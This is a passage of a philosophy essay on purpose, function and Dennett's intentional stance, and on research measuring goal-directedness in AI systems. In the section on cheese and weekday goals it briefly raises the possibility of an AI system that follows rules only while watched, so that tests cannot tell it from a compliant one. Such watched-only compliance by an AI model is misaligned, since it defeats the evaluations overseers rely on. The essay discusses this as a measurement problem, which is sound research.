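The closure account also has trouble explaining how an organ can fail when the body no longer depends on it. If one of a woman's kidneys dies, she can live on the other. Nothing in her body now depends on the dead kidney, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Barandiaran and Rama would say that the rest of the body sets the rate at which each organ should work. But a body that has adjusted to one kidney may require nothing from the other, and a doctor would still say that the dead kidney had failed.

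So a history of selection makes the dead kidney faulty but not Swampman's leaking valve, while closure does the reverse. A projectionist might take such conflicts as evidence that philosophers are only making the way we talk more consistent. But the conflicts could also arise because "has a function" covers more than one kind of thing. Millikan mentions this possibility and compares it to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, though she thinks "has a function" does pick out a single kind. If she is wrong, the dead kidney and the leaking valve are faulty for different reasons, and observers contribute only the habit of using one word for both.

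## Why people ascribe purposes, and when the ascription is correct

People ascribe purposes even to things that have no ancestors and no parts that maintain one another. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard cutouts a little between exposures.

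Thirty-four women watched the film and wrote down what happened in it. Thirty-three described the figures as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" by the end of her report.

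Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to see the figures as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. They agreed partly because of how the figures moved. The large triangle comes up to the small one and stops just as the small one starts to move, so the large one seems to hit it. When 44 more women watched the film backwards, the small triangle seemed to hit the large one. All but two still saw living things acting, but their stories had much less in common. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, another about a couple arguing over their child.

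Adults also accept explanations of nature that appeal to purpose. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists to judge such explanations, and the scientists accepted more of the unwarranted ones when they had to answer quickly. *The Psychologist* reports that academics in the humanities did the same in a follow-up study. The humanities academics accepted fewer of these explanations than college students did, but no more than the scientists. So education seems to reduce the tendency, but a scientific education seems to reduce it no more than any other. De Smedt and De Cruz add that the tendency is stronger in people with little schooling and in patients with Alzheimer's disease. These findings suggest that people learn to hold back such explanations but still find them natural.

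With chatbots, fluent language has a similar effect. Users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding it didn't have. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare people's response to today's language models with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people produced long and varied text that fitted the occasion, so such text gives a strong impression of a mind. Knowing that a computer produced it may not dispel that impression. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression soon wears off with ELIZA but not with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

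What people ascribe to machines also varies with their background. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which East Asian participants who believed more strongly in spirits in nature were more likely to say that robots think, but no more likely to say that they have emotions. Among Western participants, stronger belief in such spirits was linked to saying that robots have emotions, but not to saying that they think.

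### What the experiments leave open

These studies show that people sometimes see purposes where there are none, but not that every ascription of purpose is mistaken. Heider and Simmel used cardboard shapes, which have no purposes, and Kelemen and colleagues counted how often people accepted explanations that the researchers already considered mistaken. Such tests measure only how often people see a purpose that isn't there, so they can't show how often people are right when they ascribe purposes to cats.

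To call some explanations by purpose unwarranted, researchers also have to accept others as good. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006) contrasts the idea that rain exists for plants to grow, which it calls clearly unwarranted, with the idea that we have hearts because they pump blood. A strict naturalist thinks that neither rain nor hearts have a purpose. The experiments can't support that view of hearts, because the researchers take the difference between rain and hearts for granted.

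It is also doubtful that the students thought a triangle was angry. Somebody who says that a cartoon mouse is frightened doesn't believe that the drawing feels fear. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. In their view, attributing motives lets an observer see a series of changes as a connected sequence, much as distant landmarks help a passenger make sense of the changing views from a train.

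Another explanation is that false alarms did our ancestors little harm. Freire and colleagues summarise the psychologist Justin Barrett's argument that mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is less harmful than overlooking a predator behind a bush. Suppose one rustle in 20 comes from a predator, running away does 1 unit of harm, and staying when there is a predator does 100. Over 20 rustles, a person who always runs suffers 20 units of harm and one who never runs suffers 100, so it is better to run every time, even though 19 of the 20 alarms are false.

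Barrett's explanation assumes that some alarms are correct, because the habit of attributing a rustle to an agent is useful only if the rustle is sometimes a leopard. A strict naturalist can answer that the alarms need only be correct about danger, since a leopard that wants nothing would still kill you. To decide whether "it wants to eat me" is also correct, we need an account of what it means for a leopard to want something.

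### Three ways to predict a machine

Daniel Dennett describes three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do. *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) recalls Dennett's example of a traveller who sets the alarm clock in a motel and relies on it to wake him, without wondering what controls its speed. We take the intentional stance when we ask what the thing believes and wants, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

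Each stance takes less work than the one before but adds a risk. The traveller will oversleep if the clock is broken, whereas a physicist who had examined it would have known. People rarely take the physical stance toward a chess computer unless something has gone wrong. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of predicting that the computer won't respond to a typed question because it isn't plugged in. A player who wants to predict the computer's next move does better to look for a good move, which Dennett estimates usually rules out about nine in ten legal moves.

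### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when such a shortcut picks out something real. He prints frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars, and has a program change some of the dots at random. One way to send a frame to somebody is to give the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Another is to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and add which dots are exceptions. If the program has changed a proportion *p* of the dots, the most efficient code for the exceptions takes on average about

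900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

That comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 when 10% are and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it is the full 900 bits, so mentioning the bars saves nothing.

For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. So the bars are still real when a quarter of the dots are wrong, even though someone who bets on the bars will lose one bet in four. Calling a frame "F" and sending that single letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because the code has to work for every possible frame, and there are so many frames that each name would need 900 bits.

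He then applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of square cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This rule fixes everything that happens on the grid, and the whole grid is visible.

A glider is a group of five live cells. In the diagram, O marks a cell that is on.

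```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

The top cell at step 0 has only one live neighbour, so it turns off. The empty cell below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it turns on. After four steps the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right.

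Suppose we want to know where the glider will be after 400 steps. At each step, 22 cells are live or next to a live cell, so even if we skip the rest of the grid, we have to apply the rule 8,800 times. If we treat the five live cells as a glider, we can divide 400 by 4 to find that it will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right. The cell-by-cell calculation is always right, but the shortcut can fail because a stray live cell in the glider's path may break it up. The glider is still a real pattern by Dennett's test.

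People don't think a single glider wants to go anywhere, but streams of gliders can carry signals, and Life enthusiasts have proved that a large enough arrangement of such patterns can work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Someone who knew how the machine represented chess moves could predict its next stream of gliders by working out White's best move. Without that knowledge, they would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Knowing that the machine is trying to checkmate Black is therefore useful even though a single rule determines every event.

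### The observer's choice and the saving

Dennett accepts that observers choose among patterns. Suppose Jones bets on a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown on a complicated one that is wrong less often. Jones can place more bets because his pattern takes less work, so both may get rich. Similarly, he says, two friends of a woman called Ella might ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to her and disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, yet be right about equally often in the long run. Dennett thinks there might then be no further fact about which friend had described her real beliefs.

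But neither friend chooses how well the description works. Astrologers also find patterns in people's lives, but as Dennett remarks, people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. "Five cells moving diagonally" would be a shorter description of what happens on the grid even if there were nobody to give it, whereas a screwdriver is a screwdriver only because people make and use it as one.

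The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, but switching from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most the length of a fixed set of translation rules. That addition could cancel the saving for a single frame of dots, but not for a machine of 10 trillion cells.

Dennett also imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict tomorrow's closing share prices from the particles in the brokers and their buildings. In the passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he asks whether we are believers only to observers who can't do such calculations. He answers that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict that a broker's phone call will raise a price, but unless they noticed that she wanted to buy, they wouldn't see why an email instead would have raised it too.

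So purposes depend partly on the observer, who decides whether to look for them and, where several descriptions do equally well, which to use. But whether looking for them saves any work depends on the system. This makes purposes more objective than strict naturalists allow, but less objective than many believers in purpose want, since two conflicting accounts of a creature's goals could be equally good.

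### Useful but false?

Searle would probably object that a description can be useful even if the thing lacks what the description ascribes to it. Somebody who treats a lawn as thirsty will water it at about the right times. Dennett can answer that "dry" would work just as well as "thirsty" here. An actor playing Hamlet is a harder case for Dennett. The audience can predict much of what the actor does on stage by supposing that he wants to avenge his father, and no short physical description would predict it as well, but the actor doesn't actually want to avenge his father.

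Supposing that an actor has his character's desires stops explaining his behaviour when the play ends. "He wants to give a good performance" explains both what he does on stage and why he asks afterwards how it went. Dennett can therefore say that the actor's own desires explain more of his behaviour. In Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), an AI system has agency to the extent that describing it by beliefs and goals is useful, or to the extent that it pursues coherent goals robustly in many environments. Ward considers the two conditions essentially equivalent. The actor example suggests that the first can hold without the second when an observer sees a system only in a narrow range of situations.

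This also explains what is wrong with ascribing motives to the triangles. Saying that the large triangle wants to catch the disc implies that it would have followed if somebody had slid the disc to the other side of the house, but the cardboard triangle would have stayed where it was. The movements still have a real pattern by Dennett's test, because "the large triangle chases the other two" shortens the description of the film.

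Searle could still insist that even success in every situation isn't enough. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that others can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. Thirst seems closer to the virus, because a machine might look for water whenever it ran low and feel nothing. Searle's objection is therefore strong for anything that has to be felt, but weaker for purposes, unless one assumes that nothing can pursue an end without feeling something.

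One might also require something inside the system to correspond to the purpose. The philosopher Jerry Fodor requires this of beliefs, which he takes to be formulas in a language of the brain. Dennett answers with a second set of striped frames. The program scatters black dots most thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picks a tiny vertical strip at random and gives all its dots the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although the program never drew clean bars. Similarly, a cat might seek food reliably without any single part of its brain representing that goal.

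### Prediction and explanation

A strict naturalist can grant that talk of purposes saves work and still deny that it explains anything. Sailors can predict sunset very well by assuming that the Sun goes round the Earth, but their predictions depend only on the relative motion of the two, and would be the same if the Earth did the turning. A successful prediction supports only the parts of an assumption that it depends on. If we assume that a cat wants its food, we can predict that it will go to the kitchen when hungry and find another way in if the door is shut. If it does both, we have evidence that its behaviour varies with what would get it to the food, but not yet that it pictures the meal beforehand.

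Dennett thinks that patterns of this kind are causes as well as aids to prediction. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo. Its meaning to passers-by affects the crowd more than its colour or lettering does. The owner could test this by changing one thing at a time, as scientists ordinarily do to identify causes. But the example is a weak objection to Villalobos, since people who can read a sign have language and so, on his view, have content. Sommerhoff's rat is a better example for Dennett, because moving the food changes where the rat ends up.

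*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that would separate the rat from simpler systems. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and probably no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. The cases are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. One can also say that a thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be warmer, but a single mechanism already explains every case in which it does so, so citing a purpose does not connect any cases that the mechanism leaves unconnected.

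By this condition, the bacterium described at the beginning is closer to the thermostat than to the rat. The description "it tumbles less often when more of its receptors are occupied" is hardly longer than "it swims towards food". It also predicts that the cells will gather around a compound they can't digest, which the description in terms of food gets wrong.

However, the condition implies that if physiologists found a single simple mechanism behind everything a rat does to get food, the rat would turn out not to have been seeking food, even though its behaviour had not changed. Dennett's own test avoids this problem because it compares a description with the complete list of details, not with the best rival description. But "it swims towards food" also passes that test, so both the bacterium and the thermostat have purposes after all.

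## Measuring whether an AI system has goals

Even a thermostat passes Dennett's test, but mentioning a purpose saves much more work with some systems than with others. AI researchers have tried to quantify this difference, mostly to find out whether a system has acquired goals that nobody intended. Engineers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that gives points for some results. But as Ward points out, the system may not adopt the reward as its goal, so researchers look at what the system does.

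### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe behaviour and look for a reward function that it maximises. The problem is that such a function always exists. Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor always walks to the cheese at one end. A reward of 1 for getting the cheese would explain this, but so would a reward of 0 for everything, since no behaviour then earns more than any other. A reward of 0 equally fits a mouse that always walks away, a mouse that wanders at random, and a stone. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this result to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell.

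A goal predicts behaviour only in combination with beliefs, so ruling out the reward of 0 isn't enough. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may like cheese and think the cheese is at the other end. As McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) explain in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, we can't infer preferences from behaviour without knowing the beliefs, or beliefs without knowing the preferences.

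An experimenter can narrow down the possible goals, for instance by moving the cheese while the mouse watches. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on when such experiments can in principle identify a goal. The agent has to see everything and always act in the best possible way, including in new surroundings. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

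### Prediction compared with chance

A reward of 0 fits anything the mouse might do, so it is useless for predicting what the mouse will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett in making prediction the test, and much of the later dispute concerns their measure. To apply it, one chooses a set of decisions and a candidate goal. One then imagines a range of agents, from those that achieve the goal as often as possible to those that achieve it as rarely as possible, each of which otherwise acts as randomly as it can. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the real system than random guessing does:

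score = average of [ln *P*(move) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of available moves, and *P*(move) is the probability that the imaginary agent would make the move the system actually makes. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the individual scores. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the mouse has two moves and takes the one towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same. It gives the real mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, while a coin toss gives them ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats per move. The imaginary mouse would therefore produce a particular series of ten moves, nine of them towards the cheese, about 40 times as often as a coin would.

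| Moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

A mouse that nearly always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that nearly always goes to it, because neither is likely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the first mouse's score could be given a minus sign. If every outcome earns the same reward, such as 0, the imaginary agent has nothing to pursue and chooses at random, so every mouse scores 0.

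Easy goals produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues put a simulated agent on a small grid and widened its goal from one square to four. The agent acted optimally each time, but its score for the goal fell because more ways of moving would have reached it. The score stayed high when a program searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

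The score depends on which variables researchers consider. If any pattern in a language model's output can count as its goal, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets the highest possible score, because "produce exactly this text" predicts its output perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals that concern the results of a system's actions rather than the actions themselves. But if researchers overlook the variable a system is steering towards, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

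### A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees

Abel and colleagues argue that agency as a whole depends on such choices. They start from an account like that of Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. In their view, an observer must make a choice for each of these four conditions before judging whether a system meets it. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

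One can draw the boundary of a thermostat in several ways. With a program that learns by trial and error, one can count its random number generator as part of the agent or its surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes in the model, and whether it is adaptive depends on which changes one counts. A thermostat that turns on the heater when the room gets cold is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule connecting temperature to the heater has to change.

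Abel and colleagues' example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We can say its goal is 20 degrees, just as we can say a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or to convince everybody that it is a rock. To dismiss some of these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, and they call the choice of principle arbitrary.

However, choosing what to look at doesn't determine what one will find. Suppose somebody opens a window. If the broken thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, it does regulate the temperature, and perhaps only its dial is broken. If it keeps sending the same signal while the room cools, it doesn't regulate anything. Turning the dial to 23 would reveal another difference, because only the working thermostat would warm the room. The observer has to decide that windows and dials matter, but the thermostats' behavior then determines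 the answer. The choice needn't be arbitrary either. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they help us predict or explain, though they leave this, and a mathematical definition of frames, to later work.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments vary the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, no path is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random pursues cheese as well as anything could. If the mouse is replaced by a stone, which can't move, we again can't tell its behaviour from the best possible. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

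MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives a score of 0 in all three cases. When every behaviour is equally successful, the imaginary agent acts at random and so predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this for the missing cheese and think it may also hold for the stone. They say the score for the black hole depends on how the model is set up, since the two ways into the hole could be treated as different results. But the score is still 0 as long as both results are equally good for the mouse. The black hole is the extreme case of the widening goal on the grid, so easy to reach that reaching it is no evidence that the mouse has it as a goal.

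The missing cheese does show that a score of 0 doesn't rule out a goal. A hungry mouse in an empty maze may want cheese as much as ever, and, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, 0 is the highest score that any behaviour could get there. The score describes the mouse and the maze together, so to find out what the mouse wants, we have to put some cheese in the maze, much as we have to put a sugar lump in water to see it dissolve.

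### Cheese, or cheese on weekdays?

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want to eat the cheese now or have it for later. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win in under an hour. We can always make a new goal by adding a condition to an old one, and they see no general way to tell which of the two an agent has.

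Experiments can separate some of these goals. We can swap the cheese for another piece, or offer olives beside it. But no set of experiments can vary every condition. If all the trials took place on weekdays, then "cheese" and "cheese on weekdays" predict the same moves and get the same score. This can matter a great deal for an AI system, because "follow the rules" and "follow the rules while somebody is watching" predict the same behaviour in every test that the system recognises as a test.

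Still, the argument shows only that the evidence leaves a goal's details open. If a mouse has passed the olives and gone to the cheese a hundred times, we can be fairly sure that it doesn't want olives, even though we don't know exactly what it does want.

Rajcic and Søgaard also complain that the measure treats an agent's surroundings as if they contained no other agents. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Taking this into account requires calculations that grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measure in practice, but Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it's absent.

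### Looking for goals inside

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system's internal states can distinguish two goals when its behaviour can't. Two systems might pursue the same goal by quite different means, so an internal state that indicates the goal in one may not indicate it in the other. The goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may only be aware of looking for something yellow.

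To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into classes and didn't pursue anything. One program's failure also doesn't show that the weights contained no information about the task.

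Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language model's internal activity during a task. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move step by step through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal square. Then they trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from this activity. The network labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. On average it placed both the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it was worse at finding the walls.

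Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed maps to interpret the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the failures come from an imprecise picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because in an open space two of the four directions often lead to the goal by a shortest route, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly different map. At every maze size, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the reconstruction had to assign a single position to a goal that the model located only roughly.

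It is also unclear whether the map guides the moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to represent its own position or the goal's as a different square, its choices changed only if they altered all layers at once and at certain points in the text. Even if the map does guide the moves, that would show only that the model keeps track of the goal square. It also keeps rough track of walls, which nobody thinks it wants, so keeping track of something is not enough to show that the model wants it.

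The model's behaviour with keys may be more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. We can't tell from these results whether its only goal was to reach the square and the key distracted it, or whether picking up the key was also a goal.

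### One system, many interpretations

Some researchers accept that one system has many possible goals, and study all of them. They call this "as-if" agency because they ask when we can treat a system as if it were an agent, leaving open whether it is one. McGregor and colleagues describe a system purely by how it responds to every possible series of inputs. An interpretation of the system consists of a goal and some beliefs, possibly false, about its surroundings. The interpretation is permissible if, according to those beliefs, no other behavior would give the system a better chance of reaching the goal at least once.

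They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, there is even an interpretation on which its actual behaviour is the *only* best choice. To construct it, we suppose the system believes that ever doing anything else would end all hope of success. In this framework, the deterministic systems are therefore exactly those whose behaviour some goal completely specifies, whereas Villalobos argued that a deterministic system can't have goals. But the same construction works for a stone, so the result gives little support to the view that such systems have purposes.

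An interpretation does have to stay consistent over time. Suppose we interpret an agent as wanting to win at least one prize. Its first move has a 90% chance of winning a prize and leading to room X. Otherwise it wins nothing and ends up in room Y. The rooms look the same, and the agent can't tell whether it has won. Another prize is behind the left door in room X, or behind the right door in room Y. The agent should choose the right door, although it is probably in room X, because its choice only matters if it hasn't won yet. To an observer, the agent will seem to believe it is in room Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that, for agents with unlimited memory and computing power, we can always update the beliefs we ascribe by the standard rules of probability, provided we also assume that the agent hasn't yet succeeded. So the beliefs we ascribe depend partly on the goal we ascribe.

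McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether one can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour at all. But they have not yet found a way to rank permissible interpretations, and such comparisons made Dennett's patterns more than a matter of taste. For example, the goal of doing exactly what a system does takes as long to state as the behaviour itself, so attributing that goal to the system does not shorten the description.

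Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, separate what the observer chooses from what the system contributes. The observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees, which Virgo and colleagues don't consider a physical property of the thermostat. But the thermostat is a good regulator only if there is some starting state from which it can stay within the good set forever, and the observer's choice can't make it do so. They also prove that one can interpret any good regulator as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings, although the beliefs may be trivial. They say that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, but that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

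### Relative and real

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system, but the score can still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, his velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither velocity is more correct than the other, but anyone can measure both, and he would be wrong to say he was standing still relative to the train. Similarly, "this mouse scores 0.37 for getting the cheese in this corridor" is true or false regardless of who measures it.

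Velocity has a rule for converting between frames, which agency may lack. Adding the first two speeds gives the third. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and McGregor and colleagues say that the rival interpretations of a system can differ greatly in character and don't seem to be related by any simple transformation. In standard utility theory, by contrast, the different scales that represent a person's preferences are usually related simply, much like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

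MacDermott and colleagues prove two limited rules. The first is that changing a goal's units or zero point doesn't change the score. The second applies when a decision affects a later result only through an earlier one. If the mouse's action now can affect its hunger tomorrow only through whether it gets the cheese today, its score for cheese today is at least as high as its score for hunger tomorrow, using the best-fitting goal for each. This rule gives only an inequality between scores for different targets, and neither rule covers redrawing the agent's boundary.

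A property can be both relative and real even if no rule converts one measurement of it into another. Chocolate can poison a dog in amounts that are harmless to a person. Vets have to learn toxicity species by species because no simple formula converts it from one species to another, but toxicity is still not a matter of opinion. Without a conversion rule, though, results are hard to compare. If two laboratories test the same AI system with different variables and get scores of 0.4 and 2, we can't say whether they disagree.

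*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) handles this by comparing systems only when the observer has made the same choices about what to observe and for how long, just as drivers compare speeds relative to the road. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry that goals are mere interpretation by pointing out that measuring them requires naming a candidate goal, which makes the interpretation explicit. This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it doesn't show that a goal that fits is the system's own, because several goals may fit equally well.

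Other authors look for a criterion that depends less on the observer. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), if we called something an agent whenever an observer could identify a state it prefers, the word would no longer distinguish anything. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that as-if accounts of agency vary with the observer, and looks at how a system initiates its actions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) requires an agent to have a certain kind of mechanism, because a mimic may behave just like an agent. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies moving patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. It leaves open whether we could measure goal-directedness by the shape of the region from which a system returns to its usual state.

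These proposals would reduce the observer's role but not remove it. A mechanism exists whether or not anybody looks for it, but somebody still has to decide that this mechanism, rather than another, makes a system an agent. Abel and colleagues could call that decision part of a frame. The best reason to choose one mechanism over another would again be that it explains more of what the system does, including what it does when conditions change, such as when somebody moves the cheese.

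A regulator may not need to know what an AI system really wants. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a test of how far a system functions like someone who acts on purpose. It scores purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, all of which one can observe from outside. They argue that these depend on design choices, such as how long the system's memory lasts, how far ahead it plans and how freely it can use tools. If so, a company could lower a system's score by shortening its memory or removing some of its tools.

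## How language and social coupling could produce content

A mouse can get a high score for pursuing cheese whether or not anything in the mouse is true or false. Villalobos's second claim is that truth and falsity arose with language. Defending it requires explaining what language adds that mice and frogs lack.

### Where biology seems to stop short

Hutto and Myin's "hard problem of content" is to explain, using only what science already recognises, how a state can be accurate or inaccurate. Naturalists usually appeal to covariance, structural similarity and biological function.

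A smoke alarm goes off when there is smoke, but also when someone has a hot shower. If it means whatever it covaries with, it means "smoke or steam", and it is right every time. As Roberts explains in a review of Hutto and Myin's earlier book, *Radicalizing Enactivism*, we can use covariance to predict when a state will occur, but not to work out what it represents. Structural similarity doesn't help much, because seven pebbles in a row match the days of the week as well as they match any other seven things in order.

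Function is a better basis for content, since it lets us say what an alarm or an eye is *supposed* to respond to. But Hutto and Myin think that we can explain everything a frog does about flies without giving it content, and that function supplies the wrong standard for content. A rabbit might run from every rustle because false alarms do it little harm. If a state in the rabbit means "there is a fox", it is usually false, but if it means "there may be a fox", it is reasonable every time. The rabbit runs and its ancestors survived in either case, so its history doesn't determine which of these the state means.

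Roberts finds most of this criticism convincing but is surprised that the book omits a theory by Jerry Fodor. On that theory, an alarm that both smoke and steam set off means "smoke", because its response to steam depends on its response to smoke, but not the reverse. Steam sets off the alarm only because it scatters light as smoke does. An alarm that did not respond to smoke would therefore not respond to steam either, while engineers could build one that responded to smoke but not steam. The theory picks out smoke, but one can still ask why a dependent response should count as *false* rather than just secondary. The hard problem is a serious challenge to biological theories of content, but it does not prove that they must all fail.

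### Three bases

Hutto and Satne suggest asking how creatures with content came from creatures without it, rather than looking for the arrangement of causes that content consists in, as philosophers had done. They want help from three schools that used to compete, which the philosopher John Haugeland had compared to players on the bases of a baseball field.

Neo-Cartesians, such as Fodor, think that content starts inside individual minds. Neo-behaviourists, such as Dennett, think that a creature has beliefs if we can make good sense of its behaviour by ascribing them. Neo-pragmatists, such as Haugeland, think that content comes from shared practices with standards of correctness.

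Kiverstein and Rietveld summarise Hutto and Satne's objections to all three positions. The neo-Cartesians have not explained how selection and learning produce states that can be true or false. The neo-behaviourists risk making belief a matter of what observers say, and they must also explain the observers, who already need the concept of belief. The neo-pragmatists have to explain how people came to follow shared standards.

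Hutto and Satne's solution is for each school to explain less. The first-base school would explain Ur-intentionality, an animal's directedness without content, instead of truth. The third-base school would explain how language and custom added truth. The second-base school could then say that interpreters learn the concept of belief from their language, and that the animals they interpret are at least really directed at things.

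According to *Behaviourism Redux*, the plan explains only why people *ascribe* content, since there isn't really any mental content to explain. Hutto and Myin reject that view and say that they believe in content. If there were only ascriptions, we would be projecting beliefs onto humans, as Villalobos thinks we project purposes onto bacteria.

### Two neighbours and a sofa

Maturana asks what has to happen in an organism before it can share a language with another. He thinks that a structure-determined system never takes instructions from outside, so his answer can't be that one organism sends the other a message. He calls talk of information transfer "at best, metaphorical". In Villalobos's version of the theory, communication is the coordination of behaviour between organisms that keep triggering changes in each other. Ants coordinate using chemicals and crickets using sound, without transmitting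 any content.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Tomas, share no language and are carrying a sofa down the stairs. Tomas goes first, walking backwards, so he can't see the steps. At first, they only push and pull each other. When he steps down, the sofa drags her forward, and her next step pushes it against him. Each person's movements trigger changes in the other, but the other's own strength and balance determine what those changes are.

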